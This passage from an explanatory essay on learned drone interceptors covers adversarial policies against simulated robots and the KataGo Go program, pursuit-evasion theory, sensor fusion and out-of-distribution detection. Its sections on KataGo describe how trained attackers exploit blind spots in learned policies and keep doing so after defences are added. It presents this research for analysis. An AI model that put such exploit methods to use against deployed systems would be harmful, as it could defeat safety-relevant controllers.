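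To check whether any strange opponent would have had this effect, Gleave and colleagues tested opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of the blocking and sumo games, though they won 30% to 50% of some penalty shootouts. Most of the victims could therefore cope with unfamiliar behaviour that nobody had optimised against them. The hovering drone is an exception, perhaps because an evader wins when time runs out, whereas a motionless blocker wins only if the runner fails to reach the line.

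The adversarial policies did worse when the rules limited how oddly they could behave. A sumo wrestler loses by falling, so the adversarial wrestler could not lie down and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling wrestler, but against two other victims the kneeling wrestler won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than a normal opponent did. An attack drone faces a similar constraint because it still has to reach its target.

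Gleave and colleagues also tried to defend the runner by training it against the adversarial blocker. This cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against a normal blocker unless it trained against both. When they repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new blockers won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them.

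### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not especially good at their games, so more skilled systems might not have shared their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo learned by playing against itself and was far stronger than the best human players.

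The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained used only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker.

The second attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level, and training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human amateurs could beat this attacker, so it had learned to exploit a particular weakness in KataGo without becoming good at Go. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game and often fell sharply only one move before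 it lost the ring.

KataGo lost less often when it looked further ahead. Its search budget is measured in visits, where each visit is one step in exploring how the game might continue. Even with ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of its games with a slight variation of the attack.

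These results are now history, since they concern old versions of KataGo. The newest systematic tests are those by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, who examined three defences. The first was the developers' own, which by then included more positions and much more training. For the second, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in a different way, in case the weakness came from the old type. They trained new attackers against each defence:

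| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
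| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence lost a large share of games to at least one new attacker. Most of the attacks were variations on the ring. The differences looked minor to human players, who could defend against all of them about equally well. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings but not the danger that rings pose in general.

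The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat, but its win rate dropped to 4% when that program used 4,096 search visits per move. During the nine rounds, each retrained program also learned to beat the attacker it had just trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. Over the whole series, attack took 18 times as much computing as defence. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing, but in their tests the attacker could train again after each defence.

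### From simulated opponents to real interceptors

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, October 2026) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It describes a research interceptor with a wingspan of 1.7 metres and a camera in its nose. A trained detector finds the target in the picture, a Kalman filter estimates the target's position and velocity, and a learned policy turns those estimates directly into throttle and control-surface commands.

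In simulation, the learned policy caught 78% of strongly accelerating targets, compared with 54% for proportional navigation and 62% for pure pursuit. It coped better with manoeuvres than these fixed rules did, and its training had included accelerating targets.

When the target flew straight at 20 metres per second, pure pursuit moved ahead of the learned policy, catching 91.8% of targets compared with 70.2%. The training targets had flown at no more than 12 metres per second in any one direction, and van Hamersveld and colleagues note that the faster target was partly outside the training distribution. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap, because a fast target that flies away also lowers the closing speed, which gives pure pursuit more time to aim.

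The target's direction mattered even more. The policy had trained mainly on targets flying away from it, and it caught 83.3% of targets that it approached from behind. It caught about half of the targets that flew towards it or crossed its path at an angle. Pure pursuit caught only around a third of these, so they are hard to catch in themselves and not just unfamiliar to the policy. Most of Ukraine's interceptors can't catch jet-powered drones from behind, so they face the same difficulty.

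The team then flew the interceptor against a real drone whose pilot tried to avoid it. Three of six engagements succeeded, although calling them successes involves some judgement because the pilots steered the aircraft apart at the last moment to prevent a collision. From video, van Hamersveld and colleagues estimate distances of about 3, 6 and 8 metres in these three engagements. In simulation, 3 metres counted as an interception. The true closest distances in the second and third engagements were probably smaller than the estimates.

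In one failure, the detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft, which the human operators also mistook for the target. The policy chased it normally. Its training had included noisy and missing detections but never false ones, and it had no way to distinguish a wrong target from the right one.

Other failures came from inputs outside the range of the training data. In two of eight flights against a virtual moving target, the interceptor turned away, probably because the Kalman filter had produced a position estimate far outside that range. An earlier policy also used the time since the engagement began as an input. In real flights the software ran continuously, so this number soon grew larger than any in training and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input.

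A much larger mismatch did little harm. A programming error made turning about twice as hard in the training simulation as in reality, but the policy still intercepted real targets, and the team found the error only after the flights. The policy had trained with randomly varied aircraft properties, wind and sensor noise, which may be why it tolerated the error. As with the detectors that worked in fog but failed in front of trees, the size of the change did not reliably predict the damage.

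Gavin and colleagues' pursuer has had a much easier test in the real world. A real drone flew indoors against a familiar, simulated evader and caught it seven times in 28 seconds, with motion-capture cameras supplying the pursuer's position. The fully simulated experiment also assumed perfect information. The pursuer's catch rates would probably be lower with a camera, but the assumption rules out poor perception as a cause of the hovering result. The experiment also assumed that pursuer and evader were equally agile, which fits neither the heavily loaded Shahed nor the fast jet-powered models.

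In the robot and Go experiments, the attackers could practise as much as they liked against an exact copy of the victim. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversarial policy for 20 million time steps. Wang and colleagues' attacker could also query KataGo's network about any position while planning its moves. Russia has nothing like this access to a working Ukrainian interceptor. If it captured one with its software intact, it could run many more trials than it can in combat, but it would still have to reproduce the sensors and flight conditions.

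An attacker may also be able to practise against a substitute for its real opponent. When Wang and colleagues played their ring attacker against two other superhuman Go programs without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program that someone else ran on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. The strategy transferred to other programs much better when a person could adapt it than when the attacker played it unchanged.

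Ukrainian interceptors that learned from the same videos could share such weaknesses. To exploit one, Russia would first have to find it, either in combat or by testing a similar enough system.

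## Can an interceptor be built to cope with any manoeuvre?

Gavin and colleagues' pursuer, which rarely caught a hovering drone, had trained against a single evolving opponent. Training against many different opponents widens the range of manoeuvres a pursuer can handle, but it doesn't guarantee that the pursuer can handle a manoeuvre left out of training. A branch of mathematics from the 1950s can be used to work out when a pursuer can force a capture whatever its target does. The answer depends mostly on speed and agility, which training cannot change. Interceptor designers can also rely on features of an attack drone that its builder cannot easily change, such as its weight, destination and engine noise.

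### Training against a stored population

In population training, a policy practises against a stored collection of varied opponents instead of only the latest one. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues designed such a scheme for a duel between two equally capable quadrotors in an arena the size of a room. The collections start with a few hand-written opponents. The evaders among them hover, circle or fly figures of eight, and the pursuer uses a version of proportional navigation. A first learned pursuer and a first learned evader practise against these and then join them. Training continues for 13 generations, each with the same steps:

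1. The software freezes every policy in both collections, so that no opponent changes while a drone is learning.
2. It measures how often the latest pursuer beats each stored evader, and how often the latest evader beats each stored pursuer.
3. A new pursuer, which starts as a copy of the last one, trains for 50 million simulated steps against stored evaders, meeting the difficult ones more often. A new evader does the same against the stored pursuers.
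4. Both new policies join the collections.

If w is the learner's win rate against an opponent and N is the number of entries in the collection, the chance of drawing that opponent is

0.7 / N + 0.3 × (1 − w)² / (sum of (1 − w)² over all entries)

Suppose the learner beats four opponents 90%, 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The hardest then takes up 39% of the practice and the two easiest 18% each. Uniform sampling would give each opponent 25%. The first term keeps old opponents in the schedule, which protects against forgetting. The learner isn't told which opponent it is facing, so it has to find one way of flying that works against the whole mixture.

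Sánchez Roncero and colleagues compared this weighted sampling with uniform sampling and with training on the latest opponent only. Each method's final drones flew against those from the other two. A method's "balanced" score is the lower of its win rates as pursuer and as evader, so it needs both a good pursuer and a good evader to score well. Averaged over three training runs, weighted sampling scored 0.59, uniform sampling 0.40 and latest-opponent training 0.27.

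Those duels all began from nearly the same positions. Across 60 starting arrangements that varied more, the scores fell to 0.44, 0.19 and 0.15. Starting positions had also varied in training, so unfamiliarity probably does not explain the drop. Some arrangements may favour one side, which would lower the scores because they count only the weaker role.

With starts spread over the whole arena, even the best pursuer caught learned evaders in just 43% of duels within 10 seconds, and allowing 20 seconds raised this only to 44%. It did better, at 71%, against a scripted evader with a repulsion rule. No policy had trained against that evader, but the researchers had used it when choosing the sampling settings.

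Weighted sampling did worse than uniform sampling against the simplest evaders, mainly because it neglected the hovering one, which shared an entry with the circling and figure-of-eight evaders. Suppose a pursuer beats the two moving evaders 95% of the time and the hovering one 40% of the time. If all three appear equally often, the shared win rate w is about 77%, and (1 − w)² is about 0.05. A separate entry for hovering would have a value of 0.36, nearly seven times as high. Giving hovering its own entry fixed this, but the scores above come from the version without the fix.

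The weakness was easy to fix once somebody noticed it, but it shows how much population training depends on human choices about which opponents to include and how to group them. The grouping matters because an average over a group can hide a bad result against one member.

The researchers then flew the policies on real quadrotors without further training. They tried several pairings of learned, scripted and human-steered drones in 42 flights. The pursuer from weighted population training flew in 31 of them and caught the evader in 27, including all five flights against a hovering drone. Against learned evaders, it made 10 captures in 13 flights. The evader from uniform sampling was the hardest to catch. The pursuer caught it in two of five flights and left the arena in two of the others. These tests were slightly easier for the pursuer than the simulation, because it had to come within 15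 centimetres of the evader rather than 10, and had 12 seconds to do so rather than 10. Motion-capture cameras supplied both drones' positions.

The training reward also shaped how the pursuer approached. To discourage violent collisions, the reward was reduced when the two drones closed faster than 1.5 metres per second, and the median closing speed at capture was 0.73 metres per second. An interceptor that has to meet a jet-powered drone head-on needs to close at high speed, and training against more varied evaders would not produce that behaviour unless the reward changed too.

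### More pursuers and more kinds of variation

Gavin and Bronz applied population training to three pursuers with nets chasing one equally agile evader, in simulation only. Half the practice was against the latest opponent and half against stored ones, weighted towards the difficult. Training took about five and a half hours on one computer. The table gives the catch rates over 10,000 episodes for each pairing:

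| Pursuers trained against | Scripted evader | Evader trained on scripted pursuers | Evader trained on latest pursuers only | Evader trained on stored pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted evader | 65.2% | 43.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| The latest evader only | 69.3% | 62.5% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Stored evaders | 88.1% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The last column shows the largest gain, but the pursuers in the bottom row had trained with the strongest evader, so the 88.4% does not measure how they handle an unfamiliar one. The first three columns are better evidence of that. Against another unfamiliar evader, which steered through a less agile autopilot, the same pursuers had a catch rate of 76.9%, partly because the evader crashed by itself in 14% of episodes.

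In this study, the population-trained pursuers (bottom row) outperformed the other two teams even against the easy scripted evader, although one of those teams had trained only against that evader. A broader policy can therefore do better against every type of opponent when the narrow one was not very good to begin with.

The pursuers learned a habit that would not work outdoors. Gavin and Bronz again penalised the evader for flying near the walls, which kept it in a zone in the middle of the arena. The pursuers learned to drive it towards the edge of that zone and catch it when it turned back. Practising against more evaders from the same simulator could not correct the habit, because all of them were reluctant to cross the edge.

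Designers can also vary the aircraft and the sensors, as van Hamersveld and colleagues did for their fixed-wing interceptor. They raised the difficulty in stages, until the aircraft's properties differed from the standard values by up to 30% and the camera lost the target for long stretches instead of single frames, which is harder to compensate for. This practice seems to have helped. In one of the three successful engagements with a real, manoeuvring target, the detector failed to find the target for at least 1.7 seconds.

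Adding variation made the interceptor more robust, but the policy never reached the 75% interception rate it needed to move on from the hardest stage it attempted. In real flights against a virtual moving target, it came within 3 metres in four of eight attempts.

### When a pursuer can force a capture

In 1951 Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began to publish reports on pursuit that later grew into the book *Differential games* (1965). In such a game, two players steer continuously, within limits on their speed and turning. The pursuer wants to make the time to capture as short as possible and the evader wants to make it as long as possible. The value of the game is

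T = min over pursuer strategies of (max over evader strategies of the capture time)

If T is finite, the pursuer has a strategy that captures the evader within time T, however the evader flies. Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020), in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*, point out that if one player's behaviour is given, the game reduces to a one-sided optimisation problem for the other. Training a pursuer against an evader with a fixed policy solves this easier problem, so the result holds only for that evader.

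The simplest game shows how a guarantee is possible without any data on past behaviour. Suppose both drones can turn instantly and the pursuer can always see the evader. The pursuer flies straight at the evader's current position at speed v₁, and the evader flies at speed v₂. The evader can open the distance by at most v₂ each second while the pursuer closes it by v₁, so a chase that starts at distance d lasts at most

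d / (v₁ − v₂)

In the earlier example, a 300 km/h interceptor 1 kilometre behind a 185 km/h Shahed would catch it in about half a minute if the drone flew straight away. In this idealised game, that is the drone's best option. Any swerve shortens the chase because less of the drone's speed is directed away from the interceptor.

The interceptor also has to catch the drone before it reaches its target. *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2021) describes the standard tool for checking this, a circle containing every point that the evader can reach before a faster pursuer catches it. In the example, the circle extends 1.6 kilometres ahead of the drone. If any part of the target lies inside the circle, the drone can always reach it before being caught. If the interceptor starts 5 kilometres behind the drone instead of 1, the circle is five times as wide.

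An interceptor must also reach the attacker's height in time. *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (2025) splits a chase between two drones into a horizontal and a vertical part. The attacker wins if it reaches its goal before the defender can match its height, even if the defender has already caught up horizontally. A crew that launches late against a high-flying drone can lose this way even if it makes no mistakes in the chase.

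### Turning limits and late information

Real aircraft cannot turn instantly, and this limit can cancel an advantage in speed. Isaacs's best-known example is the homicidal chauffeur game, in which the driver of a fast car that turns badly tries to run over a slow but nimble pedestrian. Whether the driver can force a collision depends on their relative speeds, the car's turning circle and how close counts as a hit.

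If both players are cars, there is a precise answer. Morgan (2011), in *Interception in differential pursuit/evasion games*, recounts Isaacs's argument that a faster car that can turn at least as tightly will always win: it can "first go to E's starting point and then follow his track", where E is the evader. The mathematician Cockayne later found a weaker pair of conditions that are both necessary and sufficient when the cars move at constant speed:

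v₁ > v₂ and v₁² / R₁ ≥ v₂² / R₂

Here R is the radius of a car's tightest turn, and v² / R is its sideways acceleration in that turn. The pursuer has to be faster than the evader and able to accelerate sideways at least as hard. If the pursuer travels at 300 km/h and the evader at 185 km/h, the radius of the pursuer's tightest turn can be up to 2.6 times the evader's.

A pursuer that can brake needs less to guarantee a capture. In *Pursuit-Evasion Between a Velocity-Constrained Double-Integrator Pursuer and a Single-Integrator Evader*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) let the evader change direction instantly and limited the pursuer's acceleration. The pursuer could still force a capture as long as its top speed was higher than the evader's. Quadrotor interceptors are closer to this model because they can slow down and reverse, while fixed-wing interceptors, which stall if they fly too slowly,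 are closer to the cars.

These results assume that the pursuer knows where the evader is. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) studies defenders that receive every position late. Such a defender can follow the attacker's old positions forever without catching it, even when the defender is faster. A weapon that cannot correct its course in flight has a similar problem. In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, Isaacs analysed a marksman shooting at a target that manoeuvres to make its future position hard to predict. The marksman can maximise the probability of a hit but cannot guarantee one. An interceptor with a working camera is better off because it can keep correcting its course, but it loses this advantage whenever the detector loses the target.

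A strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent can also work badly against a poor one. *One Apollonius Circle* describes a game with two faster pursuers in which the standard optimal strategy can make the pursuers' commands flip rapidly back and forth if the evader stands still. A perfect evader would never stand still, so that case counts for little when the optimal strategy is calculated. The learned pursuers had trouble with hovering drones for much the same reason.

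### Why retraining cannot catch a faster target

Morgan gives a general condition for guaranteed interception, which is that the interceptor must be able to reach any place the target could reach, at the same time. A target with a higher top speed than the interceptor breaks this condition because it can reach distant places first.

A drone that is faster than its interceptor doesn't need a clever manoeuvre to escape. *Prying Pedestrian Surveillance-Evasion* (2024) studies a pursuer that tries to keep an evader within a fixed observation range. A faster evader can always get out of range by holding its heading. This takes at most twice the range divided by the difference in speed. For a range of 800 metres, an interceptor at 300 km/h and a jet-powered drone at 500 km/h, that is at most 29 seconds.

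The interceptor loses this race because of its top speed, not because of a gap in its training data, since straight flight is probably the most common behaviour in any collection of drone tracks. Retraining can change the commands that the network sends to the motors, but no command can raise the top speed. Engineers can restore the guarantee only with a faster aircraft.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor shows that a successful policy can be far from meeting this condition. Their real target flew at roughly 15 metres per second. They estimate the interceptor's top speed at about 40 metres per second (144 km/h), which is slower than an ordinary propeller-driven Shahed, so it could not catch one from behind.

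A slower interceptor can still hit a faster drone if it starts in front. Suppose the drone flies straight, and let φ be the angle at the drone between its direction of flight and the line to the interceptor. The two can meet only if the interceptor is ahead and

sin φ ≤ v₁ / v₂

If the interceptor flies at 300 km/h and the drone at 500 km/h, φ can be at most about 37 degrees. Ignoring the time it needs to climb, an interceptor 10 kilometres ahead could start up to 7.5 kilometres to one side of the drone's route and still reach it. But the region of possible starting positions turns with the drone, so even a well-placed interceptor can end up outside it when the drone changes course.

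Adding more slow interceptors doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader* (2020) cites a proof that a faster evader can avoid any number of slower pursuers if they have to touch it exactly. Nets, or warheads that work at a distance, make capture possible, but the pursuers still have to surround the evader and close in without leaving a gap. *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (2026) develops a capture guarantee for pursuers that encircle an evader without knowing its speed or heading at any moment, but it assumes they know its maximum speed.

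A worst-case guarantee therefore still depends on assumptions about the opponent, but they concern how fast and sharply its drones can fly instead of how they usually fly. These limits change less often than flight patterns, because changing them takes a new engine or airframe instead of a new flight plan. But they do change, as Russia's switch to jets showed.

### What an attack drone cannot cheaply change

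An attack drone has to carry an explosive charge and enough fuel for a long flight, and it has to reach a particular place. Van Hamersveld and colleagues put the range of Shahed-type drones at up to 2,000 kilometres. Each of these requirements restricts how the drone can evade an interceptor.

Fuel limits constant manoeuvring on the longest flights much more than it limits a brief dodge. Hard turns use more energy because they increase drag. In the aerodynamic model that van Hamersveld and colleagues used, part of the drag grows with the square of the lift, so a turn that needs twice the lift of level flight makes that part four times as large. A drone that weaves all the way to its target also flies further. A 15% longer route takes about 15% more fuel, which means a smaller charge or a nearer target. But a drone with a range of 2,000 kilometres and a target 1,000 kilometres away has plenty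 of fuel to spare, and a single swerve in front of an interceptor uses almost none.

A drone's limited acceleration is more useful against a dodge. If a heavily loaded drone can accelerate at no more than 10 m/s² in any direction, then by the formula for prediction error it can get at most 1.25 metres from its predicted position in half a second. A warhead that destroys targets within 3 metres, the distance that van Hamersveld and colleagues assumed, would cover every possible dodge in that half-second if the interceptor had aimed accurately. This calculation doesn't require examples of earlier dodges, only a correct acceleration limit for the airframe, which engineers could estimate from wreckage and radar tracks.

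The need to reach a target helps the defence most, because an attack drone that flees for good has failed. Defenders can place interceptors near a power station and let the drones come to them, which reduces the advantage of the drones' speed. But *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games* notes that an attacker at least as fast as the defender can be sure of reaching some targets, such as a long straight border, if the defender must reach the attacker's exact position to stop it.

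Evasion can also help the attacking side when the evading drone is destroyed. *Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders* (2025) considers one faster defender that guards a circular area against intruders arriving one after another. An intruder that cannot escape can still draw the defender into a bad position for meeting the next one. An interceptor that explodes is used only once, but its crew has to deal with the next drone too, and a long pursuit keeps them occupied.

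### Combining sensors

A drone also gives off or reflects several kinds of signal, and some are harder to hide than others. A new coat of paint changes what a camera records. Detectors that listen for radio traffic depend on the drone transmitting, which *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (2025) mentions among the reasons for false alarms. A drone on a preset route can fly without transmitting. But an engine makes noise and heat as long as it runs, and an airframe of a given size and shape reflects radar. *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) describes radar as working in any light or weather, while microphones can tell drones from birds by the sound of the propellers. Radar and microphones are therefore useful together, because small drones and birds can look alike on radar.

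Suppose a camera misses 20% of drones and a microphone array misses 30%, and their errors are independent. If either sensor can raise the alarm, the pair misses only 6% of drones, but it also raises more false alarms. If the camera raises one for 1% of harmless objects and the microphones for 2%, the pair does so for about 3%. If both sensors have to agree, false alarms drop to 0.02%, but the pair misses 44% of drones. More sophisticated methods combine the sensors' scores instead of their yes-or-no answers. This gives a better trade-off, but reducing misses still increases false alarms.

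Measured results mostly favour combining sensors. Dong and colleagues describe a system that combined radar with a camera. In tests where objects partly hid the drones, it found 83.7% of them, and 93.0% of its detections were correct. It did better than camera-only detectors, but its developers have not released the recordings, so others cannot check the size of the gain. On another collection of recordings, a network that used sound alone identified the type of drone 98.0% of the time, and one that used sound and video did so 99.3% of the time. A third system combined a camera, radar and a laser scanner on the same collection and reached only 81.4%. Dong and colleagues warn that such figures should not be compared directly because the labels and measures differ, but the figures do not support the idea that more sensors always produce a better result.

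High scores from a single sensor can also be misleading. Bayizere trained a network that recognised drones by sound with 98.1% accuracy, but a simple method using four statistics reached 93.3% on the same recordings, because the clips without drones came from unrelated collections and were easy to tell apart from those with drones. Adding that network to a camera would help less in a real soundscape than its score suggests.

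Field experiments by Lee and colleagues, reviewed in *A Multimodal Transformer Approach for UAV Detection and Aerial Object Recognition* (2025), found that combining cameras, radar and microphones helped as long as each sensor was minimally reliable. It is less clear what to do when good sensors disagree. According to *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), Suttorp and colleagues tested a method that gives less weight to conflicting evidence from ordinary and infrared cameras. It did no better than plain averaging, but the two cameras almost never disagreed, so the test barely covered the kind of disagreement an opponent would cause by deceiving one sensor.

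Most of this protection applies on the ground. Interceptors are single-use, so their makers keep the onboard equipment cheap. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' aircraft carries one camera. An attack drone that several ground sensors have tracked can still escape in the last seconds if the interceptor's camera loses it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues suggest that future interceptors could combine the camera with position estimates from ground radar, which would at least help them find the target again.

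### What breadth costs

Preparing for unusual targets can weaken an interceptor against ordinary ones. Van Hamersveld and colleagues deliberately chose a cautious policy to make it more likely to work outside the simulator. They write that varying the aircraft's properties by up to 30% lowers performance, and they are not certain that so much variation was necessary. They also rewarded the policy heavily for keeping the target in view, which makes it more reliable when the camera is unreliable but hinders interception when the camera works well.

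Their simulations give a rough estimate of when this trade is worthwhile. The learned policy's catch rate was 16 percentage points higher than pure pursuit's against strongly manoeuvring targets and 21.6 points lower against the fastest straight-flying ones. In a mix of just these two kinds, the learned policy would catch more only if over 57% of the targets manoeuvred. That threshold would be lower for slower targets, because pure pursuit had no such advantage against them, and training the policy more on fast targets might also lower it.

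Population training has a similar drawback when practice time is limited, because practising against rare opponents leaves less time for common ones. Gavin and Bronz's results show that this need not reduce performance, but it can do so even against the easiest target, as with the neglected hovering drone. Developers can find out which has happened only by testing against each kind of target separately, including the easy ones.

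An interceptor could in principle carry both a learned policy and a fixed guidance rule, pure pursuit, which it would use against targets that fly straight. It would have to recognise early enough which kind of target it was chasing, and a drone that flew straight until the last moment would cause it to use pure pursuit when it needed the learned policy.

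## Can the system tell that it is facing something new?

An interceptor that switches between a learned policy and a fixed guidance rule has to detect when its target is unlike the ones it trained on. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A ground crew could use the same warning to recheck a strange track before launching. Some methods test each input separately, while others use a batch of inputs or a run of prediction errors, which takes longer but provides more evidence.

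### Scoring a single input

The quickest check is to look at the probability the classifier gives each category. If even the most likely category gets only 40%, the input may be of an unfamiliar kind. Other methods take the numbers the network computes just before its final answer and measure how far they are from those it computes for the training examples.

A network trained only to choose among known types of drone will assign an unknown drone to one of them, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether the drone is new. Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* that such networks are often overconfident about unknown drones. They used recordings of drones' radio signals, treating 18 classes as known and 6 as unknown. Their system first separates unfamiliar signals from the known classes, then groups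 the unfamiliar ones into possible new types of drone. The system can't help with a drone that flies a preset route without transmitting.

In November 2026 Almansour and Tonguz published a test of six methods that score how novel a single image is. The familiar photographs were the aerial images of land on which they had trained their networks. The new ones came from the second collection, on which the networks were less accurate. When one new and one familiar photograph were picked at random, the methods scored the new one higher 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new photographs, the methods also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones.

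The new photographs came from a different source than the familiar ones but showed the same kinds of subject, so an aircraft with a new shape might be easier to flag. The methods took only 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per photograph, but they ran on a data-centre graphics chip that a cheap interceptor would not carry.

### Comparing recent data with the training data

One odd image may just be a rare event. A batch of recent inputs is stronger evidence, and statistical tests can compare it with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one feature, such as speed, and compares the shares of training and recent values that lie below each possible cut-off. If the largest gap is bigger than chance would normally produce, the test indicates a shift.

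Almansour and Tonguz ran eight detectors of this kind on batches of 16, 32 and 64 photographs. Larger batches generally made detection more reliable. One detector, based on the Cramér–von Mises test, found most shifts even with 16 photographs, while one based on the Hellinger distance found few until the batches were larger. The results also varied with the network and the type of shift. Their measure counts only shifted batches, so it does not show how often the detectors would raise false alarms on familiar ones.

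Their timings include the calculation but not the time needed to collect a full batch of frames. At 30 frames a second, a camera needs about half a second to collect 16 frames and just over two seconds to collect 64. An interceptor that locks on to a jet-powered drone head-on has less than four seconds before impact. Successive frames also show the same drone against nearly the same background, so 64 of them contain much less evidence than 64 photographs of separate scenes.

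An older experiment avoided this problem by taking only one image from each run. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network to predict which of two images was more recent. If nothing has changed over time, the network can be right only half the time on average. The software keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 1.46 after each correct prediction and by 0.54 after each wrong one, and issues an alert when the score reaches 100. Without a shift, the chance that it ever issues an alert is at most 1%.

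The researchers tested the method in a flight simulator, where a small aircraft used a camera to taxi along a runway as day turned to night. The alert came after an average of 14.45 evening runs, compared with 37.44 and 161.18 for two versions of an earlier method. Reaching 100 takes 13 correct guesses in a row, so the new method raised the alert almost as early as it could. It missed no shifts in 100 trials and raised two false alerts in 300 trials without a shift. In a laboratory test, a robot navigated by a visual target that the researchers gradually covered with white strips. The alert came on the 21st attempt, and the robot failed on the 30th.

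Luo and colleagues did not intend the method to trigger action within a single run. For air defence, it could at most warn crews between engagements. Thirteen drones could arrive quickly, since Russia launched about 200 Shahed-type drones a day in October 2026. But with these multipliers, the score tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. If it always recognises a new kind of drone but does no better than chance on the rest, the new kind has to make up about a quarter of all tracks. A new kind that made up 2% of tracks would usually go unnoticed. Multipliers closer to 1 would make the method more sensitive to small shares, but it would then need thousands of tracks.

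### Watching prediction errors grow

If the gap between a tracker's predictions and later measurements keeps growing, the target may have started to move in a way that the motion model does not cover. Software can monitor this gap without access to the predictor's internals.

Errors also rise and fall when nothing new is happening. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, found that predictors of road traffic alternate between a state with low errors and one with high errors, for example when a car cuts in. An alarm that went off at every large error would therefore be wrong much of the time. Their method divides the errors into short blocks and measures how far the pattern in each block, including how one error follows another, lies from the usual pattern. It adds up the evidence in a running total W:

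new W = max(0, old W + D − ζ)

D is the distance for the latest block and ζ is an allowance for normal variation. The alarm goes off when W passes a threshold. Suppose ζ is 0.5 and the threshold is 1. An ordinary block with a distance of 0.3 leaves W at zero. If the distance then rises to 0.9 and stays there, W grows to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the alarm goes off at the third of these blocks.

The method gave a shifted case a higher score than an ordinary one 93% of the time on recordings of highway traffic and 84% of the time on crowded, unstructured city roads. Two methods that judged each moment separately did so between 58% and 74% of the time. But when Guo and Su set the threshold to catch 95% of the shifts, their method also flagged 24% of ordinary cases on highways and 39% on the city roads.

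A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay. W also never builds up if a new behaviour keeps the average distance below the allowance ζ. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires the engineer to specify the smallest shift worth detecting when nobody knows what the new errors will look like. An opponent could stay below that limit, although a drone that barely raises the prediction error is also easier to hit.

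### Error margins that widen after a miss

A tracker can also give each prediction an error margin, such as a circle that should contain the drone 90% of the time. One method, conformal inference, uses the radius that would have contained 90% of the true positions in past predictions. This works while new flights resemble the old ones. If the drone starts flying differently, it may be outside the circle far more than 10% of the time.

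Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the margin after every prediction. Let α be the target share of misses and αₜ the share that the current margin allows for, based on past errors. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ sets the size of the steps. Gibbs and Candès used a target of 10% and a γ of 0.005. With these values, a miss lowers the allowed share from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the margin. A hit raises it by 0.05 percentage points, which narrows the margin slightly. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

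In the long run, the actual share of misses approaches the target. The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them. Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting how strongly stock prices would fluctuate. Fixed margins missed too often for some stocks in turbulent periods, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae's stock in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive margins contained close to 90% of the actual values, measured over two-year periods.

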